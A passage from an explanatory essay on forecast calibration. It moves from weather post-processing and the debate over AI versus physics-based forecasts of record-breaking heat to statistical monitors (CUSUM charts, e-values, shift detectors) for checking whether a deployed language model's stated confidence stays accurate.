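| Flat | Consistent with good calibration |
| U-shaped | Forecasts too narrow |
| Hump in the middle | Forecasts too wide |
| Higher on the left | Forecast values too high |
| Higher on the right | Forecast values too low |

The U shape is easy to see even when the error is moderate. If forecasts have the right average but half the correct standard deviation, the lowest and highest tenths of the PIT histogram each contain 26% of the observations instead of 10%. After Schuhen and colleagues corrected the British ensemble, its histograms were nearly flat, with slightly too many observations at the low end, meaning that unusually cold readings were still a little more common than forecast.

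A forecast can be well calibrated, and have a flat histogram, without being useful. In a stable climate, a service could get a flat histogram by issuing the long-term distribution of July temperatures as its forecast every day in July. Gneiting and colleagues therefore aim for the narrowest forecasts that are still calibrated.

Combining all the forecasts in one diagram can also hide problems. For German gusts, the raw ensemble and the service's regression were noticeably worse calibrated in the run started at noon than in the one started at midnight, while EMOS was better calibrated at noon. A service that checked only one run would have misjudged all three.

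### What services run

The German weather service has long used regression to correct its forecasts. Its main system covered 5,400 locations worldwide as of January 2024, according to Primo and colleagues. It corrects the service's own global model and ECMWF's separately, then combines the results. A related system gives the probability that the weather will exceed official warning thresholds.

The service had also developed a system for correcting whole ensembles but had not yet put it into regular operation. For gusts up to 27 knots, the system fits each station separately. For stronger gusts, it pools stations with similar climates into nine groups, because a single station has too few such gusts to learn from. It then fits the final probabilities for all stations together. Pooling provides more examples of dangerous gusts but assumes that forecast errors are similar across the stations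 in a group.

In the Swiss system, one EMOS equation combines a detailed regional ensemble with a coarser global one, and fitting the equation sets the weight of each. This lowered the CRPS by about 30% compared with the raw regional forecasts and 9% compared with correcting the regional forecasts alone. The regional forecasts end after five days, so the researchers tested ways to avoid a sudden jump by shifting the weight to the global model over three hours.

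Vannitsem and colleagues describe how weather services test and monitor such systems. Before using a correction, the service should test it on past data from several seasons. Afterwards, the service keeps scoring it to confirm that it performs as well as it did in the test and to catch faults early. When the weather model changes, the service needs to test the correction again, even if the correction itself is unchanged.

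Some services now also run AI models that learn to forecast from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. ECMWF put its AI model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version, trained with a variant of the CRPS, that July. EMOS needs only past forecasts and observations, so it can correct these models too. Reforecasts take much less computing with an AI model, but those for dates in its training data would understate its errors, so a service needs forecasts for other dates to calibrate it.

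## Recalibrated forecasts on record-breaking weather, and what carries over

A record-breaking temperature is the closest counterpart in weather to a novel, high-stakes query, because the local archive contains nothing like it and people are least prepared for it. A correction such as EMOS is fitted almost entirely to ordinary days, so its success on those days doesn't show how accurate it will be on a record-breaking one.

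### Record heat in 2022

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) examined land temperatures worldwide in 2022. In each of 351,848 grid cells, they counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest one from 1979 to 2017 for the same month and hour. They compared forecasts made 12 hours to five days ahead by ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 runs, the same ensemble corrected with EMOS, and two AI ensembles from Google (WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen). They fitted the EMOS correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and didn't update it.

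Across all days, the raw ensemble was too narrow, with a spread only 65–70% of its typical error at short range. The corrected ensemble and the AI ensembles each had a spread that roughly matched their errors. For record-breaking weather, however, the correction replaced one error with another. The last two columns of the table are for forecasts three days ahead.

| Forecast | Records above every run | Observed ÷ forecast records | Improvement in Brier score for records |
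|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| EMOS | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

For about two in five records, every run of the raw ensemble predicted too low a temperature. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than all 50 runs had predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. EMOS made such misses much rarer.

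The third column compares the number of records that occurred with the number the forecasts implied, which is the sum of all the forecast probabilities. For every 100 records that occurred, the raw ensemble implied 68, EMOS implied 139 and WeatherNext 2 implied 103. EMOS therefore overcorrected the raw ensemble, from about a third too few records to 39% too many.

Wessel and colleagues suggest that the normal distribution used by EMOS gives too much probability to extreme heat. An overall check would barely show an error like this. A normal distribution puts 0.62% of its probability more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the temperature gets that high 0.45% of the time, the forecasts imply almost 40% too many such days. But in a PIT histogram with ten bars, the top bar would be less than 0.2 percentage points short of the 10% it should contain.

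### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, constructed forecasts that pass the usual calibration test but fail for extreme outcomes. They proposed a separate test, which in practice has two parts for a chosen threshold t:

- the outcome exceeds t as often as the forecasts imply, on average;
- when the outcome y does exceed t, the values of (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)) spread evenly between 0 and 1.

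The first part checks how often extremes happen and the second how severe they are. For example, the corrected forecast from the earlier EMOS illustration, with a mean of 21°C and a variance of 3, gives a 4.16% chance of exceeding 24°C and a 1.05% chance of exceeding 25°C. If the temperature reaches 25°C, the second part's value is (4.16 − 1.05) / 4.16, or 0.75. If many of these values cluster near 1, extremes are more severe than forecast. In the 2022 test, both AI ensembles came close to passing both parts.

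A more flexible correction doesn't necessarily fix forecasts of extremes. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) corrected wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations using three methods: EMOS, a neural network and a generative model. None was tail calibrated above 12.5 metres per second, a speed that winds exceed about one time in 40. EMOS looked well calibrated overall but gave too little probability to very strong winds, the opposite of its error on record heat. A hospital that recalibrates its model on ordinary questions therefore can't assume that any remaining error on unusual ones will be in the safe direction.

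The researchers then added a penalty for tail miscalibration when training EMOS. One version cut measured tail miscalibration by 65%, but nearly tripled overall miscalibration and worsened the CRPS by about 5%. When they instead gave strong winds extra weight in the CRPS, tail miscalibration fell by 45% and the CRPS hardly changed. Both methods need past examples above the threshold, and for a true record there are none at that location.

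### Are physics-based models better on records?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues had reached a very different conclusion about AI models in April 2026, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared three AI models, and operational versions of two of them, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. The test covered records set in 2018 and 2020, including 162,751 heat records in 2020.

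Most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES over all days, but HRES had smaller errors on heat, cold and wind records at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in the training data. They say HRES can exceed those values because it uses physical laws. They expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble because these learn from the same archive. In a 2026 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), one of the researchers called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

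Wessel and colleagues reply that the study compared different kinds of forecasts. The AI models it tested produce a single forecast, and because they are trained to minimize squared error, they learn to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES computes one possible outcome. Suppose the record is 38°C, and there is a 30% chance of 40°C and a 70% chance of 34°C. The average is 35.8°C, so a model that forecasts averages predicts no record even if it is based on the right probabilities. An ensemble can show the 30% chance of a record.

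They also object to measuring errors only on days when a record occurred. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that if people judge forecasts only after catastrophes, it becomes worthwhile to always predict one. Selecting cases by outcome also makes good forecasts look too mild. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that reviews its sales forecast on the days when strawberries run out by noon.

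The effect can look just like a ceiling. Suppose the correct forecast every day is a normal distribution with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. On days above 24°C, the temperature averages 24.7°C, so the central forecast is 4.7°C too low. On days above 26°C, it averages 26.6°C, and the central forecast is 6.6°C too low. The shortfall grows with the threshold even though nothing is wrong with the forecast. Someone who predicted 25°C every day would seem very accurate if we checked only the days above 24°C, even though the prediction would be useless on other days.

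The share of records above every run has the same defect, because it ignores false alarms. EMOS did as well as the AI ensembles on that measure, partly because it gave too much probability to records in general. It did clearly worse than them on the Brier score, which covers all days.

Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, so they also compared HRES with one AI model on cases where both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better. The difference between averages and single runs explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it can't explain everything. If a single run and the real weather are independent draws from the same distribution, the run has a larger expected squared error than the average, even on record days. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage.

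One possible explanation is that HRES forecasts heat records too often. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three AI models on records in 2022. The team includes the first author of the April study. HRES forecast 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred. It missed 47% of those that occurred, while the AI models missed 70–82%. But 65% of the heat records that HRES forecast never happened, compared with 29–50% for the AI models.

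HRES generally came first when the score counted only records that occurred. When the score also penalized false alarms, the AI models generally did better, especially at longer lead times, though that score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. The researchers split the scores into parts and found that the models' forecasts were about equally informative and differed mainly in calibration. In an earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) recalibrated every model in the same way and found that the AI forecasts were then more informative in most settings, including for records. But they fitted the recalibration to the same data they scored, so a weather service could not count on the full benefit.

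The data used to check the forecasts may also have affected the result. Wessel and colleagues used the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. When checked against ERA5 instead, the AI ensembles lost much of their lead over the raw physics-based ensemble, and at some lead times they fell behind. They were ahead again when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with Brier scores for records 7–19% better than the raw ensemble's. Even so, about half the station records exceeded every run of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the raw ensemble.

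Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the April comparison on a coarser grid and found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking for temperature records. For wind records, HRES had the smallest errors with every combination of references. The evidence that those AI models have a real weakness is therefore stronger for wind than for heat.

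They also tested four AI ensembles on heat that beat the old record by at least two standard deviations of that month's yearly maximum. In forecasts made two days ahead, all four scored 55–62% better than ECMWF's ensemble. But ECMWF's ensemble was easy to beat, because its probabilities implied 8.3 times as many of these events as occurred. Two of the AI ensembles implied more than twice as many as occurred, and the other two implied about a third too few. These figures come from only 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

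WeatherNext 2 was well calibrated for record heat but did less well on storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested it under its research name, FGN, on tropical cyclones in 2025. FGN gave better position probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms. However, it forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and medium range, and its ensemble still had calibration errors. The study included only storms that occurred, so it can't show how often the models forecast a cyclone that never formed.

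For record heat, the evidence now favours the AI ensembles over ECMWF's, at least for 2022, but it doesn't show that a model calibrated for one kind of extreme is calibrated for another.

### Judging a language model by its mistakes

The forecaster's dilemma also arises with language models, because people tend to examine a model's confidence after a conspicuous error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and 100 at 60%. It makes 50 errors in the first group and 40 in the second, so more than half of its errors come with 95% confidence. The high confidence of many wrong answers in the financial-archive test is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of overconfidence. Comparing average confidence with accuracy over all answers gave better evidence.

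A hospital can avoid the problem by selecting answers by question, for example by collecting every answer about newly approved drugs, right or wrong. It can then compare the number of errors with the number that the stated confidence implies. Novel queries are easier to study in this way than record temperatures, because an operator can often recognize a new kind of question before anyone knows the answer.

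### Which of weather's advantages carry over

Weather services learn the outcome of every forecast within days, which is their greatest advantage over operators of frontier language models in general use. An operator can partly make up for this by paying experts to check a random sample of answers, with extra checks on rare kinds of question, but this is expensive. If a model's stated confidence on questions about new drugs averages 97%, but its error rate is 1.4 times the 3% this implies, a hospital would need to check about 1,800 such answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

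Weather services also forecast fixed quantities. The temperature at a given place and hour means the same thing every day, so a service can define a record before forecasting. Even then, two respected datasets disagreed about most of the records in 2022. Free-text advice is harder to grade, because an answer may give the right dose but omit a warning. A hospital could have its model fill in a form with the drug, dose, unit and interval, then check each entry against a reference. Those entries could be graded much like temperatures, but only for questions that fit the form.

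Weather services have many observations and can pool those from similar stations. Providers of frontier models receive many queries but have few checked answers. They also lack a reliable way to tell which questions are alike, since distance from familiar data hardly predicted errors in the transfer experiments. In both fields, related cases can provide less evidence than their number suggests. A thousand neighbouring grid cells in one heatwave provide much less evidence than a thousand separate records, and the same is true of a thousand users asking about one news story.

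The physical equations in HRES apply to record-breaking weather as they do to any other weather, but they don't guarantee a good forecast. Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024) studied the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, which broke Canada's temperature record by 4.6°C, in *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*. In forecasts made more than a week ahead, HRES's errors were up to twice as large as in an ordinary summer, and the AI models' errors were up to three times as large.

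The AI ensembles did well on record heat in 2022 without solving those equations. One possible reason, as Van Velthoven and colleagues note, is that a local record may resemble weather that a globally trained model has seen elsewhere. A temperature of 40°C was unprecedented in London but would not have been in Baghdad. Similarly, a question can be missing from a hospital's calibration set but common in the model's training data. The record-heat results are most encouraging for questions of that kind. They are much weaker evidence about how a model would handle a question about a newborn's overdose of a newly approved drug, which is new to the model as well. Medicine has no general equations that would settle such a case. Frontier models have firmer constraints in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can reject a wrong answer.

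An operator can at least simulate questions that are new to the calibration set. The hospital could leave out one class of drugs, choose the threshold using the remaining records, and count the errors on the omitted class. Repeating this for every class would show how much selective risk varies across kinds of question not used to set the threshold. The model may still have been trained on data about those drugs, so the test would probably understate the risk for a truly new one. Wessel and colleagues mention a stricter experiment for weather models, in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model. For a frontier model, only the developer could do this, and it would be very expensive.

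Frontier deployments come closest to weather services in their ability to rerun old cases, as reforecasts do. A provider can give a new version of its model last year's questions and compare the results with answers that experts have already checked. The provider has to exclude questions whose answers have entered the training data, and update answers that have changed, such as those about a withdrawn drug. Old questions also include few examples of new kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues suggest filling the same gap for weather with climate models, which can simulate many plausible extremes that have never occurred. A hospital can invent questions about drugs that have just reached the market, but a pharmacist still has to work out the right answers.

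## Statistical monitors, with and without outcomes

Checking answers takes experts' time, so an operator would like a monitor that needs only the queries and the model's outputs. Such monitors can detect some shifts within a few dozen queries, but they can't confirm that the model's confidence is still accurate. Monitors that use checked answers can test calibration directly, but there are few checked answers for rare kinds of queries.

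### Comparing new queries with old ones

An input test checks for any difference between recent queries and the calibration set. A common version trains a classifier to distinguish recent queries from calibration queries, then tests it on queries held back from training. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance. With 200 held-back queries, half from each set, it would get 113 or more right by chance less than 5% of the time, so the operator treats a score that high as a sign of shift.

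The test needs no information about the model, so it can't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. If the ward software starts adding a bed number to every query, the classifier will tell old queries from new ones almost perfectly, even if the model's answers are as good as before.

Statistical monitors can also miss a rare but dangerous kind of query. Suppose one new query in a thousand concerns a drug that never appeared before, and nothing else has changed. Even the best possible classifier would tell new queries from held-back ones only 50.05% of the time, and the hospital would need about 6 million held-back queries for an 80% chance of noticing the change. Searching for individual unusual queries works better here, but distance from familiar data hardly predicted errors in the transfer experiments, and no input test can detect concept shift.

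### Counting the model's answers

A simpler signal is how often the model gives each answer. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. The model finds pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients in the autumn and 5% in January, and since the model hasn't changed, the difference must come from a change in the patients.

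Their black-box test compares the frequencies of the model's answers in the two periods. It works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated. If the shift is a pure label shift, the hospital can also estimate the new frequency of the disease. In the earlier scanning example, the model flagged 72% of patients with the condition and 2% of those without it, so

share flagged = 72% × prevalence + 2% × (1 − prevalence).

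At 20% prevalence, the model flags 16% of patients. If that share falls to 3.4%, the equation gives a prevalence of 2%, the true value in the example. The hospital can then calculate that only 42% of the flags are correct, without checking any new scans. With 1,000 new patients, the estimated prevalence has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

The estimate is reliable only if patients with the condition still look the same in the model's input data. Suppose instead that prevalence stays at 20%, but a new scanner makes the signs of disease fainter, so the model flags only 9% of the patients who have it. The share of all patients flagged is again 3.4%. The test raises an alarm in both cases, but in the second the hospital would wrongly conclude that the condition had become rare, while the model was missing 1,820 cases in every 10,000 patients.

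The test also misses shifts that leave the model's answers unchanged. In the influenza example, the model answers "not influenza" for everyone, with or without an epidemic. Lipton and colleagues require the answers to differ enough between conditions for the equations to have a unique solution. When the answers don't, they suggest using the model's probabilities instead. Here, the average probability of influenza would rise from 10% to about 12%, which the hospital could detect with enough patients.

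The test can be very sensitive when answers come from a fixed list. In *SHIFT-JEV*, it detected 95–99% of changes in category frequencies that monitors of confidence and of distance from familiar data missed. To use it on free-text advice, a hospital would first have to sort the answers into categories, such as the drug recommended.

### Making models disagree

Disagreement monitors are designed to ignore harmless shifts. Like PQ learning, they search for new queries where models disagree despite fitting the old data equally well.

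*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns this into a test called the Detectron. The test trains new models to be right on the old data and to disagree with the deployed model on a small batch of new inputs. Disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than getting one old example right. The test trains up to five models in sequence, each focused on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with the deployed model.

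Some disagreement is always possible, so the researchers repeat the procedure on 100 batches of old data that the deployed model never saw in training. They raise an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of the old batches. A variant compares how evenly the models spread probability across the possible answers.

They tested this variant against other monitors on three shifts: new photographs collected to resemble an existing set, tissue slides from a different hospital, and heart patients from different countries. The table gives the share of shifts each monitor detected with batches of 10 and 50 inputs, at a false alarm rate of 5% on unshifted batches.

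| Monitor | Photographs (10, 50) | Tissue slides (10, 50) | Heart patients (10, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, old against new | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% | 15%, 98% |
| Black-box test on probabilities | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% | 13%, 46% |
| Detectron | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% | 45%, 100% |

All three shifts made the deployed model less accurate, so the table can't show how often the Detectron would raise an alarm over a harmless shift. The test also needs the original training data and new training for every batch.

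Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed a monitor called D3M to remove both requirements. The final layer of their model produces a range of plausible outputs for each input. For a batch of inputs, D3M draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers from this range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's main answers. It does this for 1,000 batches of old data to set a baseline. During use, it raises an alarm if a new batch's highest rate exceeds, say, 95% of the baseline values.

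They tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The monitored model predicted which patients would die within 14 days, using about 900 inputs such as laboratory results from the first 48 hours. In one test, they trained the model on patients from before 2018 and applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M seldom raised an alarm, while the competing monitors raised more. In the other test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to data with growing numbers of patients over 85. Performance fell sharply, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

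The first result is more useful, because people will soon ignore a monitor that raises an alarm over every harmless change. The second came from an easy case. The oldest patients were nearly ten times as likely to die as the youngest (7.8% against 0.8%), and simply checking the patients' ages would have revealed the shift.

D3M also monitors a model's answers rather than its probabilities, so a shift that is harmless by D3M's definition can still make a confidence threshold unreliable. The death rate was 4.0% in the early data and 2.95% in late 2021. A model whose average predicted risk had stayed at 4.0% would have overstated the late-2021 risk by more than a third, even if it still classified most patients correctly.

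D3M detected the three shifts in the table 99–100% of the time with batches of 200 inputs, but with smaller batches its results varied widely between training runs. The comparison with the Detectron is not quite fair, because D3M ran with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron's figures match those Ginsberg and colleagues had reported at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected those shifts, which a hospital couldn't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

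Both monitors assume that the right answer to each query stays the same, and they can fail even when that assumption holds. If many different models fit the old data about as well as the deployed one, they may already disagree a lot on old inputs, so disagreement on new ones doesn't stand out. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the greatest possible disagreement is no larger on the new data than on the old, the monitor detects harm at a rate comparable to its false-alarm rate, however many queries it examines. This failure is more likely if the deployed model was inaccurate to begin with.

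### Same inputs, different right answers

Suppose two clinics use the same influenza model. In both, the share of patients with a certain set of symptoms rises from 24% to 36%. The model predicts "not influenza" for each of these patients with 75% confidence.

In the first clinic, a telephone service has begun sending in more people with symptoms. The chance that a patient with symptoms has influenza is still 25%, so the model's confidence is exactly right. The second clinic is in an epidemic like the one in the earlier example, so the model is right about these patients only a third of the time.

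Like the two hospitals in the withdrawn-drug example, the clinics have identical old records, new inputs, answers and scores, so a monitor that receives only these must behave identically in both. If it raises a false alarm about calibration in at most 5% of weeks in the first clinic, it also detects the calibration failure in the second clinic in at most 5% of weeks.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without restrictions on the model, we can determine its accuracy on new data only if our assumptions about the shift allow only one relation between inputs and correct answers. Assuming covariate shift or label shift is enough, under the same conditions as for reweighting. But as the clinics show, the two assumptions can give different accuracies for the same data, and the data can't show which assumption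 holds.

This also explains why two papers seem to conflict. Ginsberg and colleagues write that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without correct answers, whereas Lipton and colleagues show how to measure label shift without them. Both rely on an assumption that must come from another source, such as a laboratory report that influenza is spreading.

Estimates made without outcomes can still be useful when the assumption roughly holds. Garg and colleagues choose a cut-off so that the share of old answers scoring above it equals the model's accuracy on old data. If the model was right 80% of the time and 80% of its scores were above 0.7, the cut-off is 0.7. If only 65% of new scores are above 0.7, they estimate the new accuracy at 65%. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across a range of image and text datasets. However,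 the method would give the same estimate for both clinics, and confident wrong answers about a new drug would raise the estimate.

### A running total of surprises

Once outcomes arrive, a monitor can compare them with the stated probabilities. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapt the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which factories have used since the 1950s to notice small, lasting faults. The operator first chooses a kind of miscalibration to look for, such as the odds of a right answer being half what the model states. Each outcome then changes a running total S:

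new S = max(0, old S + W),

W = ln(probability of the outcome if miscalibrated ÷ probability if calibrated).

An answer with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1 of being right. Halving the odds gives 4.5 to 1, or 82%. If the answer is wrong, W is ln(0.18/0.10), or +0.60. If it is right, W is ln(0.82/0.90), or −0.10. A calibrated model gives nine right answers for every wrong one at this confidence, so S tends to fall back towards zero. If only 82% of the answers are right, S tends to rise until it crosses a limit.

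The operator sets the chart's limit by simulating outcomes from a calibrated model. In a simulation with about one false alarm per 200 predictions, the chart took 37 or 38 predictions on average to detect a halving or doubling of the odds.

Franck and colleagues also tried the chart on a new kind of input. They trained and recalibrated a network to tell vehicles from animals in small photographs, leaving out all birds and planes. The chart raised no alarm for the first 3,500 images. Birds and planes then made up half the stream, and the chart raised an alarm at the 33rd image after the change, even though the limit was set to allow only about one false alarm in 100,000.

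That speed depends on how common novel queries are. Suppose a hospital's model gives every answer 90% confidence and is right about 90% of familiar queries but only 50% of novel ones. In a chart set to look for halved odds, each novel query raises S by 0.25 on average and each familiar one lowers it by 0.026. If novel queries make up less than about 9% of the stream, S falls on average, and the chart may take almost as long to raise an alarm as it would if nothing were wrong. The hospital can avoid this by running a separate chart for novel queries, if it can recognize them.

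The chart can also miss kinds of miscalibration it isn't set to detect. Of four versions run on the birds and planes, only two raised an alarm. One was set to detect vehicles being more common than the probabilities implied, and the other to detect probabilities that were too extreme. An operator who doesn't know how calibration will fail needs to run several charts and accept more false alarms in total.

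### Why a daily test raises false alarms

The simplest way to monitor calibration is to run an ordinary statistical test every day and raise an alarm if the result is significant at the 5% level. Even if the model stays perfectly calibrated, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each day's test uses only that day's outcomes, the chance of getting through a year without one is

0.95³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.000000007,

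or about one in 135 million. The hospital should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Testing once a week still gives a 93% chance of at least one.

The hospital could instead divide the 5% by 365 and test each day at the 0.014% level. That limits the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%, but the hospital would need a new 5% allowance for the next year, and each test becomes much less sensitive.

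With e-values, monitoring doesn't need a fixed end date. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the model has not changed, like the payoff of a €1 stake in a fair bet. A gambler who starts with €1, bets only on fair games and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at €20 would finish with more than €1 on average, which is impossible in fair games. Multiplying e-values is like betting the whole stake again each time. So if the monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts and however often somebody looks.

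### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses such bets to detect changes in calibration. Its method, PITMonitor, starts from the probability integral transform (PIT), which weather services use to check whole distributions. When an outcome arrives, the monitor ranks its PIT value among all those so far. If calibration has not changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor converts the rank into a number between 0 and 1 and assigns it to one of 100 equal bins.

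The e-value is 100 times the share of earlier numbers in the same bin as the new number. If that bin holds 2% of them, e is 2, and if it holds 0.5%, e is 0.5. Without a change, every bin is equally likely and the shares add up to 1, so the average e is 1. After a change, new numbers fall into some bins more often than others, and as those bins' shares grow, the e-values tend to exceed 1.

Nobody knows in advance when a change will begin, so PITMonitor adds a small new stake, w, before each outcome:

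M = e × (previous M + w).

For outcome number t, the stake w is 1 / (t(t + 1)). The stakes (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1 over an endless stream, so the guarantee still holds. At α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. For example, if M is 8 and the next three e-values are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.2, M rises to 12, 18 and then 21.6 (ignoring w, which is negligible by then), so the third outcome triggers the alarm.

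The guarantee makes the monitor slower. The stake placed at outcome 1,000 is about one millionth, so it must grow 20-million-fold to reach 20 on its own. That takes 93 outcomes if each multiplies the stake by 1.2, and 345 if each multiplies it by 1.05.

Farran ran 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 outcomes before a change and 2,500 after. A neural network predicted a numerical value with a margin of error. The table compares the average delay in detecting the change, in outcomes, with that of ADWIN, an older detector that looks for a change in an average within a window of adjustable length.

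| Change | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

PITMonitor raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. ADWIN did better on both counts, with false alarms in 0.9% of streams, but it has no guarantee for an unlimited stream. The changes also made the model's predictions less accurate, which a monitor that tracks average error can detect. The trials didn't include a model whose confidence became misleading while its accuracy stayed the same. A calibration monitor should have the advantage in that case.

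PITMonitor's slow response to local change matters most for novel queries. At first the change affected only part of the input range, and most outcomes still looked normal. On average, PITMonitor raised its alarm only after the third step, when the change had spread furthest. A new kind of query in a hospital would also begin as a small part of the stream and might never spread. Detection becomes even harder after a long quiet period, because the bins are full of old numbers and the new outcomes gradually become part of the record against which the monitor ranks later ones.

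PITMonitor detects changes in calibration, so it isn't designed to catch a model that has been miscalibrated since launch. If answers given 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time from the first day, the ranks stay evenly spread and the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. A threshold that was too low at launch can therefore stay too low for years. The monitor can also raise an alarm because calibration has improved.

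An e-value can also test a fixed promise. Farran notes that Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel published a method in 2023 that tests whether forecasts are calibrated at all. For a hospital that promises at most 5% errors, a simple bet is that the true rate is 10%. The e-value starts at 1. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.10/0.05, or 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or 0.947. If the true rate is 10% from the first day, the e-value typically reaches 20 after about 145 checked answers. If the rate is 5% or less, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

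### Finding out what changed

An operator can't tell from an alarm alone how to respond. Recalibration can correct probabilities that have all become too high, but it can't fix a model that has become worse at ranking cases. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates these two failures in models that predict which US homeowners will repay their mortgages early.

When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so the number of early repayments can far exceed the forecast even if the model still identifies the borrowers most likely to repay early. Suppose one borrower has odds of 0.04 and another 0.01, and exactly one of them repays early. The chance that the first borrower is the one who repaid is 0.04 ÷ 0.05, or 80%. If a refinancing wave triples both odds, the chance is 0.12 ÷ 0.15, which is still 80%. Xu removes the effect of the wave by taking the monthly number of early repayments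 as given and looking only at which loans were repaid.

Xu tested monitors of both kinds on loans held by the mortgage company Freddie Mac, using 2016 to 2025 as the final test period. Xu kept one model as it was in 2015 and retrained the other every January. For both models, the monitor of the overall level first raised an alarm in January 2018. A second monitor, which checked for a serious decline in how well the scores identified borrowers who repaid, never raised one.

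A third, more sensitive monitor found a smaller weakening in the unchanged model in April 2018 and a strengthening in the retrained one in August 2019. In simulations with no such change, this monitor raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs. These results suggest that recalibration would have been the right first response for the mortgage models. The results are based on 20,000 loans a month, and the lender learned the outcome of every one.

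### How many checked answers it takes

A hospital might want to show that errors on questions about blood thinners are below 1%. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the chance of n right answers in a row is 0.99ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 checked answers without a mistake show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Every mistake raises the number required:

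| Error rate to rule out | No mistakes | One mistake | Two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

These are minimums, and a good model can miss them by chance. A model that gets one answer in a thousand wrong has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one mistake in 299 answers.

A random sample has to be much larger when the critical kind of query is rare. If it makes up one query in 10,000, the sample needs about 3 million queries to include 299 of them. At two minutes per answer, a pharmacist would need 100,000 hours to check the whole sample. A hospital with 1,000 queries a day would take more than eight years to receive 3 million. By then the drugs, the questions and the model would all have changed, so the 299 answers wouldn't describe a single system.

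Filtering the queries first avoids most of the checking. Suppose a filter selects 1% of all queries, including 90% of the critical ones. One selected query in 111 is then critical, so the pharmacist needs to check about 33,000 answers instead of 3 million. But the critical queries that the filter misses may be the most unusual ones, and the checks provide no evidence about those.

The filter doesn't make rare queries arrive sooner. Even if the hospital recognized and checked every critical query, a CUSUM chart that needs 38 outcomes would raise its alarm only after about 380,000 queries, or more than a year at 1,000 a day.

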